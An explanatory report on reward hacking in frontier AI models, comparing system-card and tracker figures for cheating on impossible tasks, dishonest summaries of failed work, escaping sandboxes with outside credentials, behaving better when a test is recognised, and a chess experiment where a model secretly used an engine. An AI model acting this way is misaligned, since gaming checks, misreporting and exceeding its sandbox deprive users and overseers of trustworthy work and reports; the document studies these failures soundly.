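Successive models often share training data and environments, so a fault found in one model can persist in later ones. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, contain several series of relevant measurements. The figures below come from *Reward Hacking*, which summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from a summary of the Fable 5 card by Digital Applied (2026), and from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

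| What Anthropic measured | Rates |
|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45.0%; Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, with a prompt against cheating | Opus 4.6: 37.5%; Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Cheating on impossible computer-use tasks | Opus 4.6: 24.0%; Mythos Preview: 13.3% |
| The same, with a prompt against cheating | Opus 4.6: 31.6%; Mythos Preview: 3.8% |
| Dishonest summaries of unsuccessful coding sessions | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2%; Opus 4.8: 3.7%; Fable 5: 4.6%; Mythos 5: 6.0% |
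| Using files or credentials from outside a weakened sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.1: 21%; Sonnet 5.5: 5.1%; Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

The newer models mostly do better, but the rows don't form a single trend. Mythos Preview's 37.5% and Mythos 5's 39% come from different tests, so their similarity doesn't show a plateau. Figures for a single test can also change after publication. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected figures for impossible tasks in the card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, about four months after publishing it.

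The sandbox series is the most useful because Anthropic reports results for all five models on the same test, which has more than 1,800 scenarios, most of them solvable only by escaping. The fall from 39% to 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be.

The newest model may behave better partly because it recognises the test. Mythos 5.2 and its twin Fable 5.2 said they suspected an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test and otherwise escaped as often as Mythos 5.1 did, it would have to recognise about 85% of the scenarios to bring its escape rate down from 21% to 3.1%. That seems high, so some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

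Models don't always voice such suspicions. Digital Applied reports that in the coding environments where cheating the grader was most likely, about 24% of Fable 5's training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks current alignment assessments are less reliable than the developers' cards and risk reports make them look. One of its reasons is that tests of whether models can act covertly seem weak, since the models probably know when they are being tested.

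A low average rate of cheating can also hide a specific fault. Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, even though some of those environments were rewarding it for guessing credentials. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. In one of them, a partner saw Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, then investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit undetected.

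Rogero reports that in June 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its standard set of software tasks. Across the industry, findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench gave the same general result, but with Claude as the exception. On SpecBench, more capable models cheated less.

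### Gray Swan's tracker

Developers can be compared only if someone runs the same test on all their models. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 to do this for 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, gives reward-hacking rates over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. Gray Swan's own announcement gives scores between 0.7% and 9.5% for the five models it names as the best, but it lists GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

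With only 25 scenarios, small differences in score mean little. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the whole gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's, but not for the gap between either of them and Grok.

Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and keeps editorial control over the findings. It also sells services to the companies it ranks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports. But Google DeepMind and xAI are also clients, so commercial ties alone don't explain the ranking.

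The tracker is better evidence of failed repairs than of successful ones. Whatever xAI and Google did to the rewards of these two models, it didn't stop them from cheating in about half or more of the attempts. A low rate could mean that the developer closed the loopholes or penalised cheating during training, or that the model recognised the scenarios as a test. The tracker can't separate these explanations because it compares finished models that differ in many ways and includes no version from before the repair. It would be more informative if Gray Swan ran the same scenarios on each new version of a model and kept some of the scenarios private so that developers couldn't train on them.

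### When the instructions are unclear

All these rates depend on somebody deciding what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (12 November 2026) argues that some tests treat a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction as an exploit. The post describes a repeat of an experiment by Dean Valentine in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt told Astra that the test would evaluate "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Stockfish, a chess engine, was available. Astra used it in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

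Hoang points out that a model trained to use tools could interpret "your ability" as including them. He therefore linked the phrase to a short file that defined it as what the model can do through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't forbid using the engine. In each of five new games, Astra read the definition first, didn't use the engine, and lost.

The five games with the definition are enough to show that it mattered. If it had made no difference, the chance that those five would be exactly the five games without the engine is about 1 in 53,000. But they are far too few to show that Astra had stopped using the engine altogether, since five games without it are compatible with a true rate of 45%. Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. With three of them, Astra never used the engine. It used the engine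 in one game when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", and in three when "your ability" was defined as "Your own knowledge". Hoang tested only Astra, and only on this task.

Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves, but he argues that failing to infer a rule differs from knowingly breaking one. Brendan Long replied in a comment that this distinction helps little if you want to use the model. An experimenter can try every phrasing and see which works, but a user has to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant.

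Clearer instructions don't always help. In a METR test from 2025, which Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% both with the original prompt and when the prompt added "Please do not cheat." It was 70% with "Please do not reward hack" and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Claude Opus 4.6 also cheated more on impossible computer-use tasks when the prompt warned against cheating. Misunderstanding may explain the chess result, but it seems unlikely to explain these results.

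A developer can measure how much of the problem is misunderstanding by running each test twice, once with the ordinary wording and once with the rule spelled out. If the exploit disappears in the second version, the instructions need repair, and the reward may too. Hoang's clearer prompt kept the original scoring, which gives one point for a win, however the model gets it, and none for a loss. A policy trained on that prompt with that scoring would learn to ignore the rule, because honest games would mostly earn zero and games with the engine would mostly earn one.
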